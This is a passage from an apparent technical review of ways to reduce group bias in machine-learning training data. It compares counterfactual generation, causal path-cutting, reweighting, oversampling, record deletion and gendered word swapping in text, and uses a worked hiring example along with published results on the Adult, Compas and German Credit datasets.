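Popoola and Sheppard require both records in a pair to have the same label, so that any difference in how a model treats them reflects group membership rather than credit risk. Like flipping copies, this preserves prejudiced labels. If the managers wrongly rejected a capable woman, she is paired with a rejected man.

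Matching can also rely too much on a few people. In the Adult data, each high-earning woman would have to stand in for nearly six high-earning men on average. Because the matches are real records, adding them amounts to giving some people more weight. When Sharmanska and colleagues added matches this way, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 85.0%, but the gap between men's and women's true positive rates grew from 8.0 to 14.8 percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 7.2 to 8.2 points. Ordinary reweighting also widened the true positive gap, to 14.3 points, but it cut the false positive gap to 1.2.

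Popoola and Sheppard use their matches to penalise the model during training, rather than adding them to the training data. They compute how much each feature contributed to the model's score for each member of a pair, and apply the penalty if these two explanations differ. They also penalise differences in error rates. On the Adult data, the parity gap fell from 0.18 to 0.08, while F1, a measure that balances missed high earners against false alarms, fell from 0.68 to 0.66. On American mortgage records from 2024, the parity gap between white and non-white applicants was already small and fell from 0.028 to 0.016. Their measure of inconsistent explanations fell from 0.360 to 0.159.

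The results on German Credit need more caution. Training with the explanation penalty alone brought the difference in error rates to exactly zero, with an F1 of 0.8235. A model that approved every customer would produce the same two figures, since 70% of the customers are good risks. The penalty may therefore have removed the difference only by stopping the model from distinguishing good risks from bad ones.

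Wo and colleagues applied matching to networks, where a model classifies people partly by their connections. They used data on 66,569 members of a social network, with region as the protected attribute and field of work as the label. Where a person was connected to someone from the same region, they substituted the most similar member from the other region. The average number of connections across regions rose from 0.73 to 8.13. The parity gap fell from 3.75 to 0.67 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 68.6% to 69.1%. The method also trains the model to hide each person's region, so matching may not account for all of the improvement.

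### Training a generator to alter the record

Sharmanska and colleagues had better results with generated counterparts. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two models against each other. A generator produces records, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here the generator receives a real record and the opposite sex, and its training rewards three things:

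- The output looks like a real record.
- The discriminator classifies it as belonging to the new sex.
- Converting it back to the original sex reproduces the original record.

The researchers don't give the GAN the income label, but copy it from the original person to the counterfactual record. On the Adult data, the GAN mostly changed marital status and family relationship, turning husbands into wives or unmarried people. It left education, type of employer, race and nationality largely unchanged. Because each income label now appeared with several marital statuses, marital status was less useful to a classifier for predicting income.

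Adding the generated records cut the difference in false positive rates from 7.2 to 3.9 percentage points and the difference in true positive rates from 8.0 to 5.0. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The true positive result is uncertain because its standard deviation across five random splits of the data was 3.7 points. The researchers then let the classifier abstain when a person and their generated counterpart received different predictions. It made predictions for 93% of the test cases, with an accuracy of 84.0%.

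The GAN alters any feature that helps the discriminator predict a person's sex, even if sex doesn't cause that feature or the feature is a fair basis for a decision. For example, it changed working hours, which many employers would consider a legitimate reason for higher pay.

*TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) first checks whether other features need to change by calculating the mutual information between each one and the protected attribute, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. If no value exceeds 0.1, it flips only the protected attribute. Otherwise, it trains an encoder to compress each record into a short code and a discriminator to predict the attribute from that code. The encoder learns to remove the information the discriminator uses. A decoder then rebuilds the record from the code and the new attribute value.

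TabChange was tested against two other generators on six real datasets and one synthetic one, covering 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. A record passed if it broke none of the patterns mined from the data and was closer to the original than any rival's record that also broke none. TabChange had the highest pass rate in eight of the 11 cases. For sex in the Adult data, 64% of its records passed, compared with 33% for the better rival. For sex in a dataset on public health coverage, only 1.5% passed, compared with 97.4% for the better rival.

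In five of its eight wins, TabChange only flipped the attribute, which gives it an advantage on closeness because nothing else changes. It won three of the six cases that used the encoder and decoder. Some dependence also fell below the threshold. On German Credit, no feature had a mutual information with sex above 0.04, yet 55% of the flipped records broke a pattern. One likely reason is that the check tests each feature separately, while many weak relationships can add up. Dahal and Kacker designed the method to produce pairs for testing models and did not train a classifier on its output, so its effect on discrimination is unknown.

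### Cutting the wrongful paths in a causal model

Instead of altering one person at a time, a developer can build a causal model of the whole dataset, remove the wrongful influences and generate new records from it. van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, do this with a separate small generator for each feature:

1. Draw a causal diagram with no loops, or estimate one from the data.
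2. Train a generator for each feature that reads only the features with arrows pointing to it, plus some random noise.
3. Generate records in causal order, starting with features that nothing else influences.
4. Cut an arrow by feeding the generator at its end a random value in place of the real one. Nothing needs retraining.

In the firm's data, cutting the arrow from sex to hiring means the generator for hiring receives a randomly chosen sex. Half the applicants are men, so a qualified person's chance of being hired becomes the average of 0.83 and 0.63, or 0.73. That is the fair rate Žliobaitė and colleagues would set, while full flipping gives the combined rate of 0.75. In a dataset with more men than women, a qualified person's chance would be closer to the men's rate.

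Which arrows to cut depends on the definition of fairness. To rule out direct use of the protected attribute, the developer cuts only the arrow from sex to hiring. To achieve equal hiring rates, the developer also cuts the link between hiring and every feature correlated with sex. Conditional fairness keeps the links from features that the developer accepts as explanatory. Under this definition, the firm would keep the link from qualification to hiring and cut the one from league membership. If the firm insisted on equal hiring rates, it would have to cut the link from qualification too. Every generated applicant would then have the same 0.45 chance of being hired, and a model trained on these records could not distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

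Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, tested how much this reduces accuracy in practice. They applied the three kinds of cut to ten generators in 2,640 runs on the Adult and Compas data, then trained classifiers on the generated records and tested them on real people's records. The table shows the Adult results for two types of generator: one built on TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, and one using diffusion, which learns to turn noise into records. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the classifier scores a random high earner above a random low earner, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The parity gap shown is the largest among the protected attributes considered.

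| Arrows cut | TabPFN: parity gap | TabPFN: ranking accuracy | Diffusion: parity gap | Diffusion: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.846 | 0.159 | 0.805 |
| Direct arrow only | 0.200 | 0.842 | 0.159 | 0.805 |
| All except through accepted features | 0.081 | 0.655 | 0.039 | 0.622 |
| All | 0.056 | 0.489 | 0.025 | 0.493 |

Cutting the direct arrow barely narrowed the gap, as expected when the other features contain strong proxies for the protected attribute. Cutting everything nearly closed the gap, but the resulting classifiers ranked people no better than chance. The middle option also made classifiers much less accurate, partly because the generator must handle combinations it never saw in training, such as a man who played in the women's league.

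Golob and colleagues then tested how much of the gap would close if the classifier merely became less accurate. In a larger study of 11 datasets, they scrambled labels until accuracy fell as far as it had after the cuts. With TabPFN, scrambling closed 98% as much of the gap as cutting every path and 82% as much as the middle option. With diffusion, the figures were 96% and 75%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the data less informative rather than from targeting the wrongful paths.

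Using a generator that adds noise to protect people's privacy, they also compared their cuts with methods that work on the finished data or classifier. On the Adult data, cutting all paths left a parity gap of 0.006, while adjusting the classifier's decisions afterwards to equalise error rates left 0.015. On Compas, the adjustment did much better, leaving a gap of 0.023 against 0.148 for the cuts. However, nearly all the methods were about as accurate as always predicting the more common outcome, so we can learn little about useful models from these comparisons. A practical advantage of the cuts is that anyone who downloads the generated table gets the correction with it.

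### Generating a dataset with no gap between groups

FairGAN generates a whole dataset in which the groups look alike, rather than a counterpart for each real person. Xu and Zhang train one generator, which produces features and a label for a given group, against two discriminators. The first learns to distinguish generated records from real ones, and the second learns to predict a generated person's group from their features and label. The generator is trained to fool both, with an adjustable weight on the second. If training succeeds, the generated men and women have the same hiring rate and the same distribution of qualifications and all other features. FairGAN needs no causal diagram, but it removes group differences that have a legitimate explanation along with wrongful ones.

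Making group unpredictable from features and label also does not guarantee equal treatment of real people. The fully flipped version of the firm's data meets this condition, yet a classifier trained on it still gives league players lower scores. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore judge synthetic data by how a model trained on it would treat people in the original population.

### Who decides what may change

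Each method depends on a judgement about which features are legitimate. In matching, the developer lists the features that make two people comparable. In DECAF, the judgement is built into the diagram and the choice of explanatory features. With a GAN, the developer makes no explicit choice, so the result depends on correlations in the data.

Researchers working on the same data differ on which features to accept as legitimate. For the Adult data, Popoola and Sheppard did not match on education because it might be a proxy, while Golob and colleagues accepted a measure of education as legitimate in every version they tried. Both accepted working hours, but according to the causal diagram that Sharmanska and colleagues consulted, the influence of sex through working hours should be suppressed. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that their choice of features is subjective. They also matched German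 Credit customers partly by age, which many laws protect.

Data cannot settle the choice of causal model either. Kusner and colleagues explain that infinitely many sets of causal equations can fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable could not single out the right one. Suppose, for example, that men's and women's scores on the firm's test are spread equally and symmetrically around their averages of 65 and 60. Under one model, a woman 2 points above the women's average would have scored 67 as a man, 2 points above the men's average. Under another, she would have scored 63, 2 points below it. The second model is implausible, but the test scores cannot rule it out, because both models predict exactly the same scores for men and women as groups and nobody takes the test as both a man and a woman.

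Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual records are worth making. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. In experiments on several datasets, two simple benchmarks also beat three existing counterfactual algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that for any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity, there is a causal model that fits the data but under which the algorithm is not counterfactually fair.

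The test scores illustrate Silva's reply. If the firm hires women who score above 60 and men who score above 65, it hires half of each group. Under the first model, the firm hires both a woman who scores 62 and her male counterpart, who scores 67, so the rule is fair to her. Under the second, her counterpart scores 63 and the firm rejects him. Silva is right that the two ideas differ, but the difference is of little use to a developer who doesn't know which model is true. Simple methods are a reasonable default for that developer unless there is outside evidence about how the features arose, such as records of who received training.

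Even with such evidence, the developer has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to ours, a point *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes about counterfactual fairness generally. When several causal diagrams are plausible, a sensible check is to generate records from each, train a model on each set and see whether the conclusions change. Kusner and colleagues cite a related technique that makes a predictor approximately fair under several competing causal models at once.

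### Whether the counterfactual makes sense

A deeper objection is that no causal diagram could be right, because sex cannot vary while the rest of a person's life stays fixed. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) challenges modularity, the assumption in causal models that changing one causal path leaves the others intact. A diagram with arrows leading out of "sex" treats sex as a trait inside a person that causes social facts outside, such as the jobs people offer her. It also implies that each of those facts could change separately while sex kept its meaning. The paper argues that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status, so a "woman" without everything that comes with being treated as a woman is no longer the person whose treatment was in question. It adds that these social meanings make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, different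 from being mean to someone over a physical feature.

Kusner and colleagues had already answered an earlier form of this objection, the claim that race and sex cannot be causes, which they consider counterproductive. They treat an imagined change of sex as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. They point to experiments that randomise the names on job applications, which change how employers perceive an applicant's race without changing the applicant.

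The reply works well for decisions made at a single moment. The question of whether a manager would have answered the same application under a man's name is clear, and an audit can test it. The reply is weaker for the test score of 67, because the counterfactual requires imagining years of different schooling, training and treatment. The earlier the difference between the sexes began, the less clear it is what the counterfactual record describes.

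Matching compares two real people, so it avoids the question of who a woman would have been as a man. Popoola and Sheppard say they do not claim causal validity for their pairs. A generated record used only as a training example can also avoid the question if the developer can defend its label. For instance, the developer could argue that someone who scored 62 without the firm's training deserves the job as much as someone who scored 67 with it. The firm could support that argument with evidence about how much the training raises scores and how trained and untrained employees later perform.

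## Changing how many people of each kind are in the data

Flipped copies and counterfactual records both depend on a guess about what someone's record would contain if their protected attribute were different. A developer can avoid that guess by leaving the records unchanged and adjusting how much each combination of group and label counts in training. The firm's records contain 30 hired women, 70 rejected women, 60 hired men and 40 rejected men. The 0.30 gap in hiring rates follows from those four numbers, so changing them can close it.

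### Weighting the existing records

Kamiran and Calders give every record a weight and leave its contents unchanged. The weight is the share of the data that the record's cell would have if the protected attribute and the label were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has:

$$W(a, y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\, Y=y)}$$

Half of the firm's applicants are women, and the firm hired 45% of all applicants, so hired women should make up 22.5% of the records. They make up 15%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 1.5.

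| Cell | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Rejected women | 70 | 0.79 | 55 |
| Hired men | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Rejected men | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |

Both sexes now have a weighted hiring rate of 45%, and the weights still add up to 200. A model that uses sex and qualification would score qualified women 0.76 and qualified men 0.73, compared with 0.63 and 0.83 without the weights. The difference in average score between the real men and women falls from 0.30 to 0.11, about the same as with a full set of flipped copies.

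Reweighting also works when the developer deletes the sex column but the file still shows who played in the women's sports league. Flipped copies did not help qualified women in that case, but the weights apply to the real women's records, so a model that infers sex from league membership still learns the corrected rate.

The small lead that qualified women now have can greatly affect who is hired. If the firm fills 60 posts from the top of the ranking, it will hire all 40 qualified women but only 20 of the 60 qualified men. The lead arises because 15 of the 70 rejected women were qualified (21%), compared with 10 of the 40 rejected men (25%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A firm that ranks people should treat such close scores as ties.

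Some learning algorithms cannot use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also propose sampling. The developer duplicates or drops records until each cell reaches its weighted count. For the firm, this means duplicating 15 hired women and 15 rejected men and dropping 15 rejected women and 15 hired men. Uniform sampling picks these records at random. Preferential sampling picks the ones closest to the boundary between acceptance and rejection, on the theory that discrimination affects borderline cases most.

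On census income data, preferential sampling did better than reweighting or uniform sampling. With a classifier that judges each person by the seven most similar records, it cut the parity gap from 0.179 to 0.001. With a decision tree, the gap fell from 0.165 to 0.033 and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. The method can overshoot. In the firm's small table, the 15 rejected women closest to the boundary are the 15 who were qualified, so preferential sampling would drop them all. Qualified women would then score 1.0 and qualified men 0.69.

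### Adding records to the small cells

Oversampling adds records to the cells that have too few. The simplest version duplicates existing records, which has the same effect as giving them more weight. SMOTE, short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new records between existing ones. It picks a real record $x$, finds its nearest neighbours in the same cell, chooses one of them, $x'$, at random, and places a new record somewhere on the line between the two:

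$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u\,(x' - x), \qquad u \text{ random between 0 and 1}$$

Suppose one hired woman has 4 years of experience and a test score of 62, and her neighbour has 8 years and a score of 66. With *u* = 0.25, the new record is a hired woman with 5 years of experience and a score of 63. Features that are not quantities need a workaround, since no value lies a quarter of the way from "nurse" to "engineer". In an experiment on the Compas reoffending data, *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) rounded each interpolated value to one that occurred in the real data.

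A developer can instead train a generator on the real records. CTGAN, one of the generators tested in *FairGen*, learns to produce new records of a requested kind, including ones that do not lie between two existing records. The generator should add records to a cell without changing the distribution within it, unlike the generators in FairGAN and DECAF, which change how features relate to the protected attribute.

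The developer also has to decide how many records to add. The table compares some common targets with reweighting. The scores hold if the new records in a cell resemble the old ones and the model uses sex or a perfect proxy for it.

| Target | Hired women | Rejected women | Hired men | Rejected men | Score of qualified women | Score of qualified men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 30 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
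| Reweighting | 45 | 55 | 45 | 55 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Equal groups within each label | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| All four cells equal | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Women's hiring rate raised to men's | 105 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Full balancing makes all four cells equal, which here takes 80 new records: 40 hired women, 10 hired men and 30 rejected men. It also raises the hiring rate in the data from 45% to 50%, so the scores of the original 200 applicants add up to about 96 expected hires, compared with the 90 the firm actually made.

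*FairUS* (Cohen-Inger, Rozenblatt and colleagues, 2024) added records to the smaller groups in the Compas data step by step. Fairness improved at first, then got worse as the groups approached equal size. The method therefore tunes how many records to add. For each label, it multiplies the difference in size between the privileged and unprivileged groups by a number between 0 and 2 to decide how many records to generate with CTGAN. An optimiser tries 200 pairs of multipliers, using earlier results to choose promising ones, and the developer picks from the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

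The table shows their results for sex in the Adult data, using a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The odds gap is the average of the absolute differences between the sexes in true and false positive rates, so the two differences cannot cancel out.

| Training data | Accuracy | Odds gap | Records added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.847 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Cells equalised with SMOTE | 0.747 | 0.041 | 85% |
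| Cells equalised with CTGAN | 0.899 | 0.117 | 85% |
| FairUS | 0.878 | 0.038 | 38% |

FairUS had the smallest odds gap in all nine tests, which covered eight datasets, though in one it tied with the original data. It added about 30% more records on average, while the two equalising methods added 98%.

The reported accuracy gain of three to five points over the real data looks too good, because a generator trained on the Adult data has no new information about income. Cohen-Inger and colleagues say their algorithm measures accuracy on the enlarged dataset, where artificial records may be easier to classify than real ones. They also say it aims to maximise accuracy on the test set. If the optimiser used the test results to choose among its 200 attempts, the best one would look better than it is. The finding that the best amount is often less than full balance does not depend on these figures.

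### How imbalance affects the decision boundary

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* works out mathematically why the sizes of the cells matter. It considers a classifier that sees a person's features *x* but not their group, estimates the odds of the favourable outcome, and accepts anyone whose odds are at least 1, or equivalently whose log-odds are at least 0. One source of unfairness is prevalence imbalance, which means that the favourable outcome is rarer in the unprivileged group. To remove it, the developer adds favourable records for that group until its rate matches the other group's. The log-odds of someone with features *x* then rise by

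$$\log\big(1 + (\mathrm{OR}-1)\,\omega(x)\big)$$

OR is the odds ratio, the privileged group's odds of the favourable outcome divided by the unprivileged group's. In the hiring table it is (60/40)/(30/70) = 3.5. The other term, ω(*x*), is the fraction of people with features *x* and the favourable outcome who belong to the unprivileged group.

If qualification is the only feature, women make up a third of both the qualified hires (25 of 75) and the unqualified hires (5 of 15). The odds for both men and women are therefore multiplied by 1 + 2.5/3, or 1.83. If the file also records league membership, ω is 1 for league players, because every hired league player is a woman, and 0 for everyone else. Women's odds are then multiplied by 3.5 and men's stay the same.

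Balancing can change who gets hired. In the record that wrongful rejections would leave, qualified women's odds of being hired are 25/35, or 0.71, so the model rejects them all. After balancing, the odds are 2.5 and the model accepts them all. Measured against the managers' labels, women's true positive rate rises from 0 to 0.83, the same as men's. In the firm's actual record, the model already accepted every qualified applicant, so the equal opportunity gap is zero both before and after balancing.

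The paper proves that balancing narrows the equal opportunity gap under certain conditions. Just below the boundary, the unprivileged group must make up a larger share of the people with favourable labels than it does overall. This condition fails when qualification is the only feature, because women are a third of the people hired at every level of qualification. The features must therefore carry some information about group membership, which is also why a group-blind classifier can treat the groups differently. Enough people with favourable labels must lie just below the boundary for shifting it to matter, and the correction must not push the unprivileged group's true positive rate above the other group's. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may help even if the developer cannot verify them.

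Group-size imbalance means one group has far fewer records than the other. It matters when a feature predicts different outcomes for different groups. Suppose women who took a career break usually do well in the job and men who took one usually do not. If nearly all the records are men's, the classifier learns to reject everyone who took a break. Adding women's records makes it more likely to accept people who took a break, because the women among them are more likely to do well than the men.

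The effect reverses where the unprivileged group has the lower rate. In the hiring table, the firm hired women less often than men with the same qualification, so doubling the number of women while keeping their recorded proportions would lower the score of every qualified applicant from 0.75 to 0.71. A firm that responds to bias by collecting more records of how it has treated women can therefore lower the model's scores.

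Full balancing removes both kinds of imbalance and also makes favourable and unfavourable labels equally common. The main theorem adds up the three effects and subtracts a penalty for imperfect synthetic records:

$$\text{reduction in gap} \;\ge\; K\Big[\log\big(1+(\mathrm{OR}-1)(\bar\omega+\kappa)\big) + c\,\big(\alpha-\tfrac12\big) + \log\tfrac{1}{\rho}\Big] - C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Here ω̄ is the unprivileged group's overall share of the favourable labels, and κ is how far its share just below the boundary exceeds ω̄. α is the privileged group's share of the data after the first kind of balancing, and ρ is that group's odds of the favourable outcome. The constants *K*, *c* and *C* depend on how people are spread around the boundary.

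The theorem assumes that at most half of each group gets the favourable outcome, so it does not cover the firm, which hired 60% of its male applicants. The Adult data meets this assumption, with rates of 31% and 11%, and its odds ratio of 3.58 is close to the firm's.

The generator's error, ε, measures how far the distribution of its records differs from that of real ones, with each cell weighted by how much of the balanced data the developer generated for it. The penalty grows with the square root of ε, so cutting the error to a quarter only halves the penalty. The penalty matters most when a cell is tiny. Fully balancing the Adult data would add 13,949 artificial records of high-earning women modelled on 1,179 real ones, or about 12 for each real record. The artificial records provide no independent evidence about high-earning women.

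If the generator were perfect and the data unlimited, adding synthetic records would be equivalent to reweighting the real ones. In practice, synthetic records can fill in regions with few real records, and a pretrained generator may add information from outside the dataset. The theory assumes that the generator's error is small. SMOTE may not meet this assumption because it places new records on lines between real ones, so the theory doesn't establish these benefits for SMOTE.

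### Choosing where and how much to add

Full balancing can leave a gap, because it equalises the sizes of the cells but not what the people in them are like. If the hired men and the hired women have different features, the same boundary may still accept more of the men. The paper therefore proposes a method called Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation, which searches for a better mixture:

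1. Split the real data into three parts. Train the generators and a classifier on two parts, measure accuracy and the equal opportunity gap on the third, and rotate.
2. Start with no added records and consider changing the amount added to one cell, up or down, in fixed steps.
3. Discard any change that costs more accuracy than a set limit, compared with adding nothing.
4. Make the change that leaves the smallest gap, provided that the improvement exceeds a minimum.
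5. Repeat. When no single change qualifies, search nearby combinations, and stop if none of those qualifies either.
6. Retrain the generators on all the training data, generate the chosen amounts and train the final classifier.

The researchers simulated two groups, one with 2,000 favourable and 3,000 unfavourable records and the other with 1,000 and 3,000. They allowed the method to lose one percentage point of accuracy. The table gives averages over 200 runs.

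| Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 61.9% |
| Full balancing by reweighting | 0.236 | 73.5% |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 0.214 | 75.6% |
| Adaptive reweighting | 0.167 | 73.1% |
| Adaptive SMOTE | 0.145 | 75.3% |

The adaptive method halved the original gap, with almost the same accuracy as full balancing. But the test set had 5,000 people in each cell, which favored models trained on balanced data. On a population as uneven as the training data, the accuracy gain would probably be smaller, and the original classifier might even be more accurate.

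In another simulation, the researchers reduced the unprivileged group's favourable records from 1,500 to 30. The unbalanced model's gap first grew and then shrank, because the model became so strict that it rejected most deserving people in both groups. A small gap can therefore mean that the model fails both groups about equally. At the extreme, the balancing methods also gave unstable results.

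The Compas experiment used sex as the protected attribute and 100 random splits of the records, and allowed accuracy to fall by up to 2.5 points. The adaptive method left smaller gaps than full balancing, whether it used reweighting, SMOTE or a diffusion model, and most of the improvement came from its first change. The label was reoffending within two years, so the gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model correctly predicts reoffending. Being "accepted" here means being predicted to reoffend, which a person would not want.

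The firm's data is too small for this kind of search. Each third would contain only 10 hired women, so changing the prediction for one of them would move the measured true positive rate by 10 percentage points. There would also be no reason to add anything, since the gap measured against the managers' labels is already zero, even if 75 hired women are missing.

The accuracy limit is a further difficulty when the labels are prejudiced. Kamiran and Calders prove that a classifier that matches the records perfectly must give up accuracy in proportion to the parity gap it removes. If the total number of hires stays the same, the smallest possible loss is

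$$2 \times P(A=0) \times P(A=1) \times \text{reduction in parity gap}$$

For the firm, that is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30, or 15 percentage points. The model would have to reject 15 men the managers hired and accept 15 women they rejected. A limit of one point would rule out most of the correction, even though every reversed decision might be right.

### Finding more real records

Adding real records avoids the errors that a generator introduces. Scarone and colleagues return to their example of a bank that uses the Adult data to decide on loans and needs at least 30,000 records. Deleting low-earning women until the share of high earners was the same for women and men would leave only about 25,600 records. The bank can find up to 3,000 more high-earning women and 4,500 more low-earning men in outside sources.

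If the bank adds only women, it needs about 3,045, slightly more than it can find. If it also adds all 4,500 men, which lowers the men's rate to 25%, it needs only 2,077 women. Or it could add the 3,000 women and delete about 70 high-earning men. The bank can then choose the option that is cheapest or that changes the data least.

Another option is to add people while keeping the overall share of each label fixed. For the firm, adding about 27 hired women and 33 rejected men does this and brings both sexes close to the existing overall hiring rate of 45%.

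The number of extra records needed grows quickly when the developer wants equality across combinations of attributes. Scarone and colleagues used a version of the Compas data with 60,798 records, in which each person has a low, medium or high risk score. They had to add 11,621 records to give every combination of sex and race (white or non-white) the same mix of scores. More than 90% of the added records were for men, and nearly 8,000 were for non-white men with low scores. An exact solution would have taken 182,394 records, but rounding to whole people made the total much smaller and left only negligible differences.

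Adding people chosen by their outcome can also distort a dataset, even if every record is genuine. If the Adult data accurately reflects the incomes of the time, adding only high-earning women makes women's earnings look higher than they were. Adding such people is easier to defend if the original collection missed them. The new records should also come from a source that assigns labels by the same standard, because another firm's hiring decisions may reflect a different prejudice.

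In their experiments, Scarone and colleagues randomly split each dataset, treated one part as the biased sample and drew the extra records from the rest. This avoided the hard part of the method, which is finding comparable records elsewhere. Models trained on the repaired samples were about as accurate as models trained on unrepaired ones, and more accurate on the Compas data. But the researchers seem to have tested each model on a held-out fifth of its own sample, so models trained on repaired samples would also have been tested on repaired data.

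### Deleting suspect records

If particular decisions look prejudiced, the developer can remove them instead of outnumbering them. Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, do this in several steps:

1. Train a model on all the records.
2. Generate many pairs of imaginary people who are identical except for the protected attribute, and keep the pairs that the model treats differently.
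3. In each of these pairs, assume that the model was unfair to the person whose prediction it was less confident about.
4. Use influence functions, which estimate how much each training record contributed to a given prediction, to rank the real records by their responsibility for those unfair predictions.
5. Delete the top 1%, retrain, and continue until the share of pairs treated differently stops falling.

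Verma and colleagues illustrate this with seven invented loan decisions, in which a bank refused a high-income Black applicant but lent to every high-income white applicant. The trained model treated 26% of the pairs differently. Deleting the refusal from the data cut the share to 0.14%, but deleting the next record on the list raised it to 16%, so the method stops after one deletion. They delete a suspect record rather than relabel it because the problem may be who was selected for the data, not the label.

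They compared the method with dropping the protected column, in eight tests on six real datasets. For each test, they tried 240 settings and reported the model that treated the fewest pairs differently. The table shows the averages.

| Training data | Pairs treated differently | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records and columns | 4.7% | 81% | 0.21 |
| Protected column dropped | 0% | 85% | 0.13 |
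| Suspect records deleted | 0% | 87% | 0.13 |

Dropping the column automatically leaves no pairs with different outcomes, since the two people in each pair become identical. It also reduced the parity gap as much as deletion did. Deletion had a clearer advantage when the researchers let the numerical features in a pair differ by up to 10%. Deletion then left 0.65% of pairs with different outcomes, compared with 1.2% for dropping the column.

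The accuracy gain is weak evidence. The researchers removed from the test set every record that any of their 240 models had marked as suspect. They reasoned, sensibly, that a model should not have to reproduce unfair decisions, but this means the method partly determines which records it is tested on. Records that contradict the general pattern are also hard to predict, so removing them would raise accuracy even if the decisions behind them were fair.

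Deletion also discards information about people who may already be scarce in the data. In the hiring table, removing 10 of the 15 rejected qualified women would raise the recorded hiring rate for qualified women from 0.63 to 0.83, the same as for qualified men, but it would also remove a quarter of the firm's records of qualified women. The loss might not matter in a dataset of millions.

### Matching the change to the cause

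When people are missing from the records and the developer knows how many, reweighting is the most direct repair. If the payroll shows that the firm hired 105 women and only 30 of their files survive, each surviving file should have a weight of 3.5. Kamiran and Calders' weight of 1.5 instead equalises the hiring rates at 45%, whatever the true rates were. Both weights work only if the surviving files are typical of the missing ones. If they are not, neither weights nor a generator can reconstruct the missing files, and the firm has to recover them.

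When the groups differ in the population, changing the cell sizes is a policy choice to accept some loss of accuracy in order to reduce the gap. A developer who accepts qualification as a legitimate ground for decisions can apply the weights separately to qualified and unqualified people, as Žliobaitė and colleagues did with their own corrections. Synthetic records are most useful in cells that have enough real people to learn from but too few for the classifier to fit well. With fewer than a few dozen real people in a cell, weights are safer because synthetic records would add invented features to data that are already uncertain.

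None of these methods corrects prejudiced labels, and synthetic records reproduce the prejudice. The generator learns what hired women look like from the women the managers chose. If the managers accepted only exceptional women, the 40 hired women added to fully balance the dataset will be exceptional too, which will reinforce the pattern that a woman must be exceptional to be hired. Unfavourable labels cause the same problem. Fully balancing the Adult data would add 5,536 low-earning women, modelled on a group that includes any women whose employers underpaid them.

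Prejudice can survive even when the data are fully balanced. Full balancing raises the score of qualified women from 0.42 to 0.63, enough for a model with a cut-off of 0.5 to hire them. Qualified men score 0.77, however, so a firm that fills 60 posts from the top of the ranking would still give every post to a man. The 35 qualified women whom the managers rejected remain in the data as examples of people to reject. Correcting the 30 wrong labels after an independent review would bring the women's hiring rate to 60%, the same as the men's, without adding any records.

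## Changing names, pronouns and other group references in text

Weighting or adding records by group requires a recorded protected attribute, such as sex. A written job reference has no field for this, but readers learn the applicant's sex from names, pronouns, and phrases such as "the women's league".

In a table, deleting the sex column produces the same model as adding a copy of every row with the sex flipped. Text has no equally clean deletion. Removing names and pronouns breaks sentences and still misses many cues. It is also useless for a language model, a program trained to predict words, because the model has to learn how people use "she" and "he". The developer wants to keep both words but remove biased relations between them and other words, such as a tendency to predict "he" near "engineer". Rewriting the text can do this. If each sentence about an engineer appears once with "he"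 and once with "she", the model still learns both pronouns, but neither predicts the job.

### Swapping words from a list

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, called this method counterfactual data augmentation. If *D* is a set of texts *x* with labels *y*, and *c* is a function that rewrites a text, the enlarged dataset is

$$D' = D \cup \{(c(x),\, y) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

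The simplest replacement rule *c* swaps every gendered word for its partner in a list of 124 pairs, such as he and she, father and mother, or actor and actress. The label stays the same, as with flipped copies. A language model needs no separate label because it is trained to predict the words in the text itself.

Lu and colleagues added two rules to keep the sentences correct. "Her" becomes "his" when it is a possessive and "him" when it is an object, and part-of-speech tagging software can usually distinguish the two. The program also leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to someone named in the text, since "Queen Elizabeth" should not become "King Elizabeth".

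That second rule causes problems for job references because they nearly always name the applicant. Suppose the firm hired a woman whose reference contains the sentence in the first row below.

| Method | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Sarah rebuilt our billing system, and her supervisor says he trusts her completely. |
| Word list, with "her" always becoming "him" | Sarah rebuilt our billing system, and him supervisor says she trusts him completely. |
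| Word list with both grammar rules | Sarah rebuilt our billing system, and her supervisor says she trusts her completely. |
| Names swapped as well | Daniel rebuilt our billing system, and his supervisor says she trusts him completely. |

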